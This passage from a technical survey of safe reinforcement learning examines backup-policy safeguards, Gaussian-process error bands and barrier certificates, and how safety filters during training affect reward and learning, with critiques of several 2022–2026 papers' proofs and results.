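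Inside a resting region, the hand-made policy always takes over from the network, with a smooth transition at the edge, so the network only has to reach one of these regions. An untrained network will usually fail, but this does no harm because RLBUS simulates its path before relying on it. If the simulated path becomes unsafe or misses the resting regions, RLBUS does not use the network to certify that state. As the network improves, RLBUS can use it to certify more states, which the learning policy can then explore.

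RLBUS computes φ for each backup policy and takes the smallest value. It replaces the maxima and minima with smooth approximations, a technique from *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023), because the quadratic program needs derivatives. Near the boundary, it also mixes in the backup actions, so it may change an action that already satisfies the condition. At the boundary, it switches to one backup policy and keeps using it until the system returns to the interior.

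Rabiee and Safari prove that the system stays in the certified set forever and that the actions respect the motor limits, however bad the network is. RLBUS checks each path only at sampled times, so the proof requires a margin for how far the system may move between samples. If the car never exceeds 20 m/s and the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, the margin is about one metre.

An update can also leave the network unable to certify some states it certified before. RLBUS updates the network only between episodes, so the guarantee holds for the next episode if its starting state is still certified, for instance by a hand-made backup policy. A real machine would have to return to such a state before each update.

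### Model-free training does not make the safety model-free

RLBUS requires the system's dynamics to be deterministic, control-affine and fully known. It uses the equations to simulate every backup path and to compute the conditions in the quadratic program. The engineer also needs them to show that the hand-made policies keep their resting regions invariant.

Only the training algorithm for the neural backup policy is model-free. Rabiee and Safari use SAC, which needs only transitions and rewards, but they get the transitions by simulating backup paths with the equations. Every action on a path receives the same reward, −φ at the path's starting state, which is higher the more safely the backup policy returns to safety from there. An engineer with only recorded data from a machine could run SAC on it but not the safeguard, which needs the equations.

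This extra training can still be useful when the equations are known, because they don't directly provide a good backup policy. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) instead uses algebraic optimisation to enlarge the resting region and find a matching backup controller. This method also needs the equations.

### The pendulum test

Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on an inverted pendulum with two state variables. The pendulum had to stay within about 2.6 radians of upright and below a speed of 2 radians per second. One hand-made backup policy held it upright and the other held it horizontal. (The printed formula for the second policy gives zero torque at horizontal, where gravity would accelerate the pendulum, so it is probably missing a constant term.) The reward was highest at 0.8 radians, between the two resting points and outside the region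 certified as safe using the hand-made policies.

Plain SAC violated the limits several times during training. SAC with the two hand-made backup policies never violated them, but the pendulum could not reach the best angle. Adding the neural backup policy raised the return, again without violations. The certified region had grown by the 100th episode and eventually contained the best angle.

This shows the intended effect on a system for which Hamilton-Jacobi analysis can still compute the largest region directly. Rabiee and Safari don't report how often the safeguard intervened or how long its computations took. At every control step, the safeguard must simulate each backup policy and calculate how the path would change if the current state were slightly different. For n state variables, a standard calculation requires n + n² differential equations, while their version requires 2n. With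 12 state variables, that is 24 equations instead of 156.

### When the prediction is uncertain

A simulation with the wrong braking power can certify a way back that doesn't exist. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) therefore learns the dynamics from experience with Gaussian processes. The safeguard predicts N steps ahead, with the learning policy acting in the first step and the backup policy in the rest. For each step, it turns the Gaussian processes' error estimates into an ellipsoid of likely states. It allows the learning policy's action only if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the resting region.

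The backup policy is linear, u = u_eq − K(x − x_eq), where x_eq is a resting point, u_eq is the action that holds the system there, and K is a matrix computed with a standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator. The theory assumes that the backup policy and an invariant resting region are given. In the experiments, Goodall computed K from a linear approximation of each environment's dynamics. For the pole on a cart and the car in a valley, software also computed the region from the dynamics. The engineer therefore needed a model to build the backup, even though the agent has to learn the dynamics.

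If the backup policy fails with probability at most ε_t after each allowed action, the probability of a violation during an episode is at most the sum of the ε_t. With ε_t = 0.0001, the bound is 2% for 200 steps and 10% for 1,000 steps. Goodall states a value of 0.00001, but most of the published bounds match 0.0001. The bound holds only if the Gaussian processes are well calibrated and the predicted states are close to normally distributed.

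Goodall tested the second condition with 5,000 samples per predicted step. The condition held at most of the steps listed for the pole on a cart, but failed at 13 of 21 steps in one obstacle task and 13 of 20 in the others. The deviations were small, but even small deviations matter for a limit of one failure in 10,000, because that limit depends on the far tail of the distribution.

The proof also has a gap. Each ellipsoid is meant to contain the state with probability 1 − ε_t, but recovery requires the state to stay inside the limits at every step, so over 20 predicted steps the probability of failure could be as high as 20ε_t. The size of the ellipsoids comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which is correct for a single limit. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of the size used in the experiments contains the state with a probability of only 99.4%.

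### Results with Gaussian processes

Goodall compared the method with model predictive shielding (MPS) and its reward-seeking version (DMPS), which were both given the exact dynamics and run without disturbances or sensor noise. At the end of training, all three stayed safe in every run on all ten tasks. The table shows the average return over five runs on five of the tasks. It also shows the measured probability of staying safe for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which have no safeguard.

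| Task | Gaussian-process safeguard | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a moving cart | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| One obstacle, harder position | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

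The differences from DMPS in the obstacle tasks are smaller than the standard errors, so they don't show that the new method is better. They do suggest that an agent can learn the dynamics, rather than be given them, without losing much reward. On the moving cart, however, agents with any of the three safeguards earned less than half of CPO's return.

These figures describe the end of training. Early in training, violations occurred because the Gaussian processes were not yet well calibrated. The algorithm also starts with random experience, which it needs to make any predictions. The method therefore does not achieve zero violations during training. At the end of training, the learning policy was still unsafe without the safeguard.

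Goodall plots the number of interventions per episode for the smaller tasks. On the hopping robot, which has 11 observed variables, the safeguard intervened at every step, so the learning policy never acted. The backup policy earned the entire return of 1,000 by keeping the robot upright, at one point per step. The safeguard always intervened because the resting region was so small that nearly every state looked irrecoverable. Goodall also did not prove that this region was invariant, but checked each candidate region with 256 simulated runs, which still allows a failure rate of about 1% at 95% confidence.

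In the obstacle tasks, by contrast, the backup policy only has to brake, and it can stop in any safe place. A horizon of 20 or 40 steps was long enough to stop from top speed, and the learning policy could explore much more freely.

Computing time is another obstacle to using the method on a real machine. For the pole on a cart, with 1,000 data points, the Gaussian calculation took 1.7 seconds to choose one action with a horizon of 20 steps and 6.5 seconds with 100, which is too slow to balance a real pole. Checking 5,000 sampled paths instead took 36 and 116 seconds, and sampling would need about 46,000 paths to support the same limit of 0.0001 with 99% confidence.

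### Learning the backup without knowing the dynamics

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy learned from a simulator or recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost already incurred in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would incur from there on, and switches to that policy when the sum reaches the budget. SOOPER doesn't require a resting region, and Wendl and colleagues also tested it on real hardware. But it guarantees only a soft constraint, on expected discounted cost.

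In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train the backup policy alongside the learning policy. The backup policy minimises the probability of ever becoming unsafe, and the safeguard allows an action only if this probability stays below a limit afterwards. For systems with finitely many states, the safety guarantee depends on what the agent knows. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If the agent estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risk directly, without a model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that the risk estimates converge, which does not protect the agent while it is still learning.

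## Certificates under uncertain dynamics: margins and probabilities

ISSA had no violations in Safety Gym, where it could test actions on an exact copy of the environment. For a physical machine, the test has to use a simulator or learned model that is slightly wrong at every step, so an action that passes may still take the machine out of the set φ ≤ 0. If the error has a known bound, a stricter test can compensate for it.

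### A margin for a bounded error

Let F(x, u) be the true next state and F̂(x, u) the predicted one, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Suppose also that φ changes by at most L per unit of change in the state. Then

φ(F(x, u)) ≤ φ(F̂(x, u)) + Lε.

If the safeguard accepts only actions with φ(F̂(x, u)) ≤ −Lε, the true next state satisfies φ ≤ 0, because model error can raise φ by at most Lε. By induction, a system that starts in the set where φ ≤ 0 never leaves it, provided that every state in the set has an action that passes this test. Errors don't accumulate, because each prediction starts from the system's actual state, which the sensors must measure exactly.

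The small robot from the ISSA sections shows how the proviso can fail. It has a top speed of 1 m/s, braking of 2 m/s² and a time step of 0.05 seconds. The example uses φ = d_min − d − kḋ with k = 0.6, the smallest value that ISSA's discrete-time rule allows. If ε limits the sum of the errors in distance (in metres) and closing speed (in m/s), L is 1 as long as k is below 1.

Suppose the robot is heading straight for an obstacle at top speed and has just reached φ = 0. During one step of full braking, it moves 0.0475 metres closer to the obstacle, which raises φ by 0.0475. It also slows by 0.1 m/s, which lowers φ by 0.06, so the lowest φ it can reach is −0.0125. If ε = 0.02, the test requires φ ≤ −0.02, so no action passes, even if the model predicts the outcome of full braking perfectly.

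A larger k gives the change in speed more weight. But the predicted φ may be too high by Lε, so an action is certain to pass only if its true φ is at most −2Lε. For ε = 0.02, this requires k ≥ 0.875, and the clearance at top speed grows from 0.60 to almost 0.88 metres. If ε is 0.05 or more, no k is large enough, because the predicted speed may then be off by half the amount the brakes can change it in one step.

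### Gaussian processes as error bands

A single ε for the whole state space has to cover the worst prediction anywhere. A Gaussian process provides an error band that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. Its kernel κ(z, z′) measures how similar two inputs are, where an input z = (x, u) combines a state and an action. A common choice is

κ(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

with a length scale ℓ that sets how quickly similarity fades. After one noise-free observation y₁ at z₁, the prediction and its standard deviation are

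μ(z) = κ(z, z₁)·y₁ and σ(z) = √(1 − κ(z, z₁)²).

σ is zero at the observed input, 0.10 at a distance of 0.1ℓ, 0.47 at 0.5ℓ, and close to 1 far away. With more observations, the formulas also involve the inverse of a matrix of similarities between all pairs of observations.

The error band is μ ± βσ. For a single input, β = 2.6 gives 99% confidence, but a safeguard queries many inputs, and the band should contain the true value at all of them simultaneously. One theorem divides the input space into M small cells, sets β = √(2 ln(M/δ)), where δ is the probability that the band fails anywhere, and adds a small allowance for variation within a cell. With δ = 0.01, β is 3.0 for one cell and 6.1 for a million, so covering a million cells only doubles the width. The theorem requires a Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics and a kernel that suits them.

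### A safety index with a learned model

Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, replace ISSA's simulator with a Gaussian process. For each action, their safeguard computes an upper bound on the next value of the safety index,

U(x, u) = φ(μ(x, u)) + Lβσ(x, u),

and accepts the action if U(x, u) < max{φ(x) − η, 0}. This is the margin from above with βσ in place of ε. Because the prediction is not linear in the action, they find acceptable actions with ISSA's search along random lines.

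The margin is small only near recorded transitions, so the data determine which actions can pass. Zhao and colleagues therefore construct the dataset before training begins:

1. Lay a grid over the state space.
2. At each grid state, sample actions until one raises ḋ, the rate at which the distance grows, by more than a set amount. Record that transition.
3. Fit the Gaussian process. It has no uncertainty at the recorded state-action pairs, and the grid spacing limits the uncertainty in between.
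4. If the spacing is too coarse for the proof, refine the grid and repeat. Otherwise compute k from the data.

If the recorded action changes the distance from d to d′ and its rate from ḋ to ḋ′, then k must exceed both 1 and

(η + d − d′)/(ḋ′ − ḋ − e)

at every grid state, where e collects the errors due to the grid spacing and the model. As in the robot example, the change in speed has to outweigh the lost distance after a deduction for errors. The rule as printed adds two of the three error terms to the denominator, although the proof subtracts all three. An engineer who followed the printed version could choose a k that is too small.

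This removes the need for a simulator during training, but the grid covers the whole state space, including unsafe states. On a real machine, someone would have to bring the system into each of those states to record a transition.

Zhao and colleagues tested the full procedure on a simulated two-joint arm next to a wall. They treated the Lipschitz constants as known and set δ = 0.01. The procedure arrived at 2,516 transitions and k = 2.54. At each position of the joints, they sampled 100 combinations of joint speeds and checked whether a safe action existed. Every sampled state had one with k = 2.54, but many had none with an arbitrary k = 0.1. In runs of 2,000 one-millisecond steps, or two seconds of motion, the true φ stayed below the computed bound.

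The arm has four state variables, so halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of grid states by 16. With twelve variables, it would multiply the number by 4,096. For Safety Gym, the researchers therefore switched to a deep Gaussian process, an approximation with no proven error band. They trained it on a million transitions from a PPO agent without a safeguard, and the results don't count that agent's violations. In one goal task, the safeguarded agent had 1% of plain PPO's average safety cost during training and 94% of its return. In a push task, the figures were 0.06% and 88%. The safeguarded agent was far safer than the constrained algorithms in the comparison, but it still committed some violations.

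### One in a million, ten million times

Zhao and colleagues' theorem covers a single step. If φ(x_t) ≤ 0, then φ(x_{t+1}) ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. If each step failed independently with probability δ = 0.01, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure would be about 0.004%.

Even a tiny failure probability per step adds up over a training run. The table assumes one in a million.

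| Steps | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% |

The expected number is the probability times the number of steps, whether or not the steps are independent. Only the last column assumes independence. A robot that acts 20 times per second takes ten million steps in less than six days.

For a 99% chance of completing those ten million steps without a failure, the probability of failure at each step has to be about one in a billion. Testing can hardly establish this, because supporting it with 95% confidence would take three billion steps without a failure, or almost five years at 20 steps per second. A calculation can reach it more easily, since if the errors are normally distributed, the margin only has to grow from 4.8 to 6.0 standard deviations. But they may not be, as the tests of recovery-based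 shielding showed.

The band for all inputs avoids this accumulation. In the setting of Zhao and colleagues, the dynamics are deterministic, so the only uncertainty is whether the band contains them. Every step is safe if it contains them at every input, but a violation may occur if it doesn't. The 1% risk therefore applies once to the whole run, regardless of length. They chose β this way for the arm, so their guarantee there is stronger than the theorem they state. Taking β from a table for a single prediction gives only the weaker guarantee.

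### Exploring when no action passes

At the start of training, the error band may be so wide that no action passes the test. Most methods then need a backup policy. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead explores at that point to gather the information it needs.

They consider control-affine systems in continuous time and allow the equations to be entirely unknown. The engineer supplies a barrier function φ with some reserve m > 0. In its simplest form, the requirement is that under the true dynamics every state has an action with

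φ̇ ≤ −λφ − m.

For each action, a Gaussian process gives an error band for φ̇, with the optimistic value at the lower end and the pessimistic value at the upper end. Among the actions whose pessimistic value is at most −λφ − m/2, the safeguard executes the one closest to the nominal action. The required reserve, m/2, is half of what is available under the true dynamics.

If no action meets this condition, the agent executes, for a short time Δt, the action with the lowest optimistic value. It then measures how the state changes, updates the Gaussian process and repeats the test. This rule for choosing an action comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler faces slot machines with unknown payouts and plays the one that could plausibly pay the most.

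Each such trial is bound to be informative, because the agent measures φ̇ where the model is still uncertain. When the test fails, the pessimistic value of every action is above −λφ − m/2. But some action truly achieves −λφ − m, so the lowest optimistic value is no higher than that. The band for the chosen action is therefore more than m/2 wide. For common kernels, a Gaussian process can be this uncertain before only a limited number of new measurements. After at most N_max such measurements, every state in the set has an action that passes the test.

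Meanwhile φ may rise, because the agent doesn't know which control inputs lower it and may first try one that raises it. Safety depends on completing all N_max trials before φ reaches zero, so Δt must be short. Capone and colleagues print this condition as a lower limit on Δt, but their proof requires an upper limit.

The car from the earlier sections shows how short Δt may have to be. With a top speed of 20 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², the barrier φ = 2 − d + 4.2v leaves a reserve of m = 1 m/s, since full braking at top speed lowers φ at that rate. With λ = 1 per second, the proof allows half a metre of φ for exploration. If the agent accelerates at 5 m/s² at top speed, φ rises at 41 m/s and uses up the half metre in 12 milliseconds. An agent that needs 1,000 measurements in that time would have to take one every 12 microseconds.

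Under these conditions, the system stays in the set φ ≤ 0 for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent needs no backup policy or prior model of the dynamics, but it must start well inside the set (−λφ ≥ m). It also needs limits on how fast the state can change and on how sharply the dynamics vary, the latter measured in the kernel's norm. Above all, it needs a valid barrier function, which for the car again depends on the braking power. Capone and colleagues suggest starting with a small region that is easy to control and enlarging it as data accumulate.

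The method was tested only in simulation, with a measurement every 10 microseconds. In a cruise control task without a prior model, the car had to keep a distance from the car ahead that grew with its own speed. The test often had no solution in the first six seconds, but the car never left the safe set in 100 seconds. A simulated quadrotor needed about two seconds of exploration. At low sampling rates, the method failed in some of 100 runs, though less often than random exploratory actions did.

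A controller that runs 1,000 times per second would be a hundred times slower than the one in these simulations. The agent also has to update the Gaussian process and repeat the test after each measurement.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) starts from a set of controls known to be safe and expands it using kernel-based confidence bounds. The method is meant to keep trajectories in the safe regions during both training and deployment.

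### Barriers for random dynamics

So far, all the uncertainty came from the agent's limited knowledge. In a stochastic system, the next state is random even to someone who knows the equations, and there may be no policy that rules out every violation. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps. Their method, KBSE, learns a policy together with a function B(x) ≥ 0 that has three properties:

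- B is at most B_0 at the starting state.
- B is at least B_u at every unsafe state, with B_u > B_0.
- From any state, the expected value of B at the next state exceeds the current value by at most c ≥ 0.

The paper's introduction describes a barrier that decreases in expectation, but the formal condition allows its expected value to increase by a small amount c per step.

To see why these properties limit the risk, end each episode at the first unsafe state or after T steps. B starts at no more than B_0 and gains at most c per step on average, so its expected final value is at most B_0 + cT. Let p be the probability that the episode ends in an unsafe state. B is at least B_u there and never negative elsewhere, so its expected final value is at least p·B_u. Hence

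p ≤ (B_0 + cT)/B_u.

With B_0 = 0.05, B_u = 1, c = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 15%, and two thirds of it comes from c. A small average increase per step adds up over a long episode, as a small failure probability per step does.

The agent doesn't know the distribution of the next state, but it only needs the expected value of B. Kernels provide this as a weighted sum over recorded transitions,

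E[B(x′)] ≈ Σ w_i(x, u)·B(x_i′),

where the weights w_i depend on how similar each recorded state and action are to the current ones. To allow for estimation error, Majumdar and colleagues add a margin of ε_N·B̄, where B̄ is an upper bound on the norm of B and

ε_N = (1 + √(2 ln(1/ζ)))/√N

for N samples and a failure probability ζ. They aim for ζ = 0.00001 but use (1 + √10)/√N, which results from a base-10 logarithm. By their own formula, this gives a confidence of 99.3% instead of 99.999%.

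The bigger problem is that the margin can make the bound on p too large to be useful. At the state where B is lowest, B cannot fall further, so an accurate estimate plus the margin makes c at least ε_N·B̄. With the paper's kernel, B never exceeds B̄, so B_u cannot either, and the bound on p is at least ε_N·T. Even with a million samples, ε_N is about 0.004, so the bound exceeds 4 over 1,000 steps. The experiments may have produced meaningful-looking bounds because the published formula for c takes the minimum over all states, although the theorem needs a c large enough for every state.

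The table shows the results on seven simulated tasks. The last column gives the highest return among four constrained algorithms that penalise cost.

| Task | Training steps | Violations in training | Stated probability of staying safe | KBSE return | Best other return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 | −165 | −120 |
| Car in a valley | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 | 93 | 94 |
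| Pole on a cart | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hopping robot | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 | 3,204 | 2,992 |
| Two-legged walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 | 3,820 | 2,042 |
| Four-legged ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 | 5,820 | 1,404 |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 | 5,483 | 5,470 |

The trained policies incurred no cost in tests on the last five tasks, and on three of these they also earned clearly more than the alternatives. But KBSE had violations during training on every task, including about one every six steps on the ant. Such violations are likely because the algorithm corrects an action only when the current state is already unsafe. It then fits a linear model to the last 500 transitions and looks for the nearest action that should lead back to safety.

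Majumdar and colleagues report that violations became much rarer later in training. On the humanoid, 90% of them occurred in the first fifth of the run. On the pendulum and the car in a valley, however, the first 90% were spread over 82% of the run, and violations were still about half as frequent after that. The paper doesn't give training violations for the other four algorithms, so the experiments don't show whether KBSE's corrections prevented any.

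## Training with a safeguard in place: what correction does to learning and reward

When a safeguard replaces an action, it changes both the next state and the data the policy learns from. The designer must choose how the learning algorithm treats a transition in which the policy proposed one action and the system executed another. This choice can determine how much reward the agent obtains, even with the same safeguard.

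### Where reward is lost and where it is gained

Some of the lost reward is due to the safety requirement itself. If the highest rewards lie in unsafe states, or if the only route to them passes through such states, no safe policy can collect them. A drone tracking a path that extends beyond the permitted space must cut the path's corners, whatever safeguard it uses.

A safeguard adds to this loss when it forbids harmless actions. For example, ISSA's index requires more clearance than braking does, which may partly explain why ISSA kept only 94% of plain PPO's return in Safety Gym.

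Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safeguard, which changes an action only if the system would otherwise leave the viable states, adds no such loss. The safeguard never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe, so that policy earns the same return with or without it. Any policy combined with the safeguard is also a safe policy, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The best return with the safeguard therefore equals the best return that any safe policy can achieve. The theorem doesn't show that a learning algorithm will find a policy that achieves this return, and learned or hand-designed safeguards are rarely perfect.

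A safeguard can also raise reward, because in many tasks a violation ends the episode. If an untrained policy has a 1% chance of failing at each step, an episode of up to 1,000 steps lasts about 100 on average. If reward per step is constant, the agent then collects about a tenth of the reward from a full episode, and it almost never practises the later parts of the task. A safeguard that prevents these failures gives it all 1,000 steps. This may explain why only the agent with the linear safety layer learned to reach the target in the spaceship tasks.

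### One correction, four ways to learn from it

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and its action is its speed. In the current state, the safeguard allows at most 0.4 m/s. The policy proposes 1.0 m/s, and the safeguard reduces it to 0.4 m/s. If executing a speed u leads to a return of 1 − (u − 0.2)², the best speed is 0.2 m/s, which the safeguard would allow, and the executed speed of 0.4 m/s leads to a return of 0.96.

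**Crediting the proposed action** means recording that a speed of 1.0 earned 0.96. The algorithm treats the safeguard as part of the environment, so the record is correct for the guarded robot, but every other proposal above 0.4 also earns 0.96. If the critic (the network that estimates the return of each action) learns this accurately, its slope at 1.0 is zero, and an algorithm that improves the policy by following this slope gets no signal to lower the speed. A policy that adds random noise to its proposals can still try lower speeds, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, only about one proposal in 740 falls below 0.4.

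**Crediting the executed action** means recording that a speed of 0.4 earned a reward of 0.96. The critic can now learn from other permitted speeds that slower is better. But it receives no data above 0.4, so its estimate at 1.0 is an extrapolation. If that estimate is too high, the policy keeps proposing 1.0. This option also requires an algorithm that can learn from actions its policy did not choose. PPO can't, because it adjusts the probabilities of actions sampled from its current policy. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) therefore store the proposed action for algorithms like PPO.

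**Penalising the correction** keeps the proposed action in the record but subtracts w times the squared correction from the reward. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36, and the reward for proposing 1.0 is 0.60. The slope of the reward at 1.0 is now −1.2, which pushes the policy towards 0.4. Below 0.4 the penalty vanishes, and the return alone guides the policy to 0.2.

In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best return, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the permitted action directly. But a policy that explores with noise is penalized for staying close to the limit. If the best speed were exactly 0.4 and the policy aimed for it, noise would push half of its proposals over the limit, and the safeguard would correct them. A large w then makes the policy aim lower than necessary.

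**Differentiating through the correction** treats the safeguard as the last layer of the policy network. The critic evaluates the executed speed of 0.4, where the slope of the return is −0.4. The algorithm multiplies this slope by the derivative of the executed speed with respect to the proposed speed to get the gradient for the proposal. That derivative is zero because the safeguard also corrects a proposal of 1.01 to 0.4. The gradient is therefore zero too, and the policy again stays at 1.0.

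When an action has several components, correcting it removes only part of the information. If the safeguard turns (1, 0) into (0.4, 0) by limiting the first component, the policy can still learn how to change the second. The policy loses information about moving perpendicular to the boundary, and it loses more at a corner where several limits meet.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this merging of different proposals into one executed action "action aliasing". Assuming that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, they compare treating the safeguard as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, and prove that both views lead to the same optimal return. For some algorithms that use a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values, the individual updates are also identical. The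 two views differ when the critic evaluates actions.

They illustrate the difference with a simulated quadrotor in a single state, where the best action is also safe. Without a safeguard, the policy reached this action after 50 updates. With the safeguard as part of the environment, the policy's proposed actions never entered the safe set, and correcting them would not have produced the best action either. Training that differentiated through the safeguard also failed to reach the best action.

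In the environment view, the problem depends on the critic's accuracy, because an imprecise critic smooths the corner at 0.4 and may leave a useful slope at 1.0. The derivative through the safeguard, however, is zero regardless of the critic's accuracy. This fits the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, in which aliasing did more harm when they differentiated through the safeguard.

The usual remedy in that case is to add the squared correction to the policy's training loss, which again pushes the policy towards 0.4. This term counts only the current correction, while a penalty in the reward also discourages actions that lead to corrections later. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that estimates future penalties. With suitable remedies, differentiating through the safeguard matched or outperformed the penalised environment view on a range of tasks.

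### Comparing the choices on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to PPO training on a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor with 12 state variables. They filtered actions through a safeguard, penalised its corrections and started episodes only in states from which it could find a safe plan. The safeguard plans 20 steps ahead with an approximate model and a bound on the model's error, so the system is not model-free, although the three changes also work with other safeguards.

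The drone had to fly a figure eight in five seconds, but the limits on its position were 5% tighter than the path. The maximum return was 250. The table compares ordinary training, with or without a fixed penalty for violations, to training with all three changes. The weight w again multiplies the squared correction.

| Training | Return with safeguard | Return without safeguard | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
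|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Safeguarded, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Safeguarded, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Safeguarded, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Safeguarded, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

The policy trained without any protection lost a tenth of its return when it later ran with the safeguard. It kept proposing forbidden actions, and the repeated corrections made the flight jerky. The policy trained with the safeguard recovered much of this loss, but its advantage over the best ordinary policy was only about 2%, small compared with a standard deviation of about 14 in the returns.

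With a small w, the policy relied on the safeguard and flew very badly without it. With w = 10, the policy earned the same average return with or without the safeguard. However, every policy in the comparison violated the limits without it, so a policy may still need the safeguard for safety even when it no longer needs it to earn reward.

Violations during training were far fewer but not zero, because the researchers had softened the safeguard's constraints so that its planning problem always had a solution. The final tests with the safeguard had no violations.

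Filtered training with safe starts reached 80% of its final return in a tenth as many steps as ordinary training. It passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps, but with all three changes each step took about five times as long to compute. In this simulation, the safeguard therefore roughly doubled the computing time needed to reach that return. On a real drone, where flight time is the scarce resource, the reduction in steps would matter more.

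Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a more varied simulation and then flew them on a real Crazyflie. With the safeguard active, the policy trained with w = 1 earned a reward of 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for ordinary training and 312 for ordinary training with a violation penalty of 1. Violations occurred in 6.3% of its training steps, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training and 14.3% with the penalty. The safeguard's error bound for these flights was the average model error plus three standard deviations. This was less than half of the largest error observed, so the safeguard offered no strict guarantee.

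### CBF-RL: removing the filter after training

A humanoid robot may lack the computing power or accurate sensing to run a safeguard all the time. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one only in training, with the aim of teaching the policy to act safely without it. The method combines filtering with a penalty and applies both to a simplified model in which the action v directly sets the velocity of a point q, such as the robot's position on the floor.

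The engineer supplies a barrier function φ(q), and the filter requires ∇φ·v ≤ −λφ. Since this is a single linear condition, the closed formula of the linear safety layer gives the correction. The reward then receives the extra term

min{0, −λφ − ∇φ·v} + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the executed one and σ sets how quickly the second part of the penalty grows.

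For the robot at the wall, let φ be minus its distance from the permitted point nearest the wall, and let λ be 1 per second. At a distance of 0.4 metres, the filter reduces a proposed velocity of 1.0 m/s to 0.4 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the two parts of the penalty are −0.6 and −0.76. In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100, which gives −136, while the reward for progress towards the goal is at most 20 per step. The penalty therefore strongly favours a policy that proposes permitted velocities without needing correction.

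The condition is meant for continuous time, but a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps

φ(q_k) ≤ (1 − λΔt)^k φ(q_0) + μ/(λΔt),

where μ bounds the error from treating φ as linear during one step. The last term tends to zero as the steps get shorter, but for a finite step φ may rise slightly above zero. The theorem also covers only the simplified point, not the joints and feet of a robot.

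In the navigation task, the point had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows the success rates in 1,000 test environments.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter after combined training raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so the policy had learned most of the safe behaviour. Once the filter was removed, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no protection, because it had never had to learn what happens when its proposed actions aren't corrected.

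The penalty accounts for most of the success without a filter. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance. But when Yang and colleagues trained with random disturbances to the motion, training with both the filter and the penalty reached 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone, so filtering appears to help under uncertainty. They report that filtered training avoided violations and learned faster in this task. Since the filter roughly doubled the success rate, it did not reduce reward in any useful sense.

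They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran the policy on the real robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps, whereas it caught its feet on them when using the policy trained without the barrier. They gave no failure rate for these demonstrations. Because all training took place in simulation, the demonstrations don't show that the robot could have explored safely in the real world.

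### FAITH: a network in place of the projection

CBF-RL still needs a barrier function from the engineer. In October 2026, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replaced both the barrier and the projection with neural networks. Their safety critic Q_s(x, u) estimates the peak harm, which is the largest value φ0 will ever reach if the system executes u now and the least harmful actions afterwards. For a deterministic system, the true value satisfies

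Q_s(x, u) = max{φ0(x), min over u′ of Q_s(x′, u′)}.

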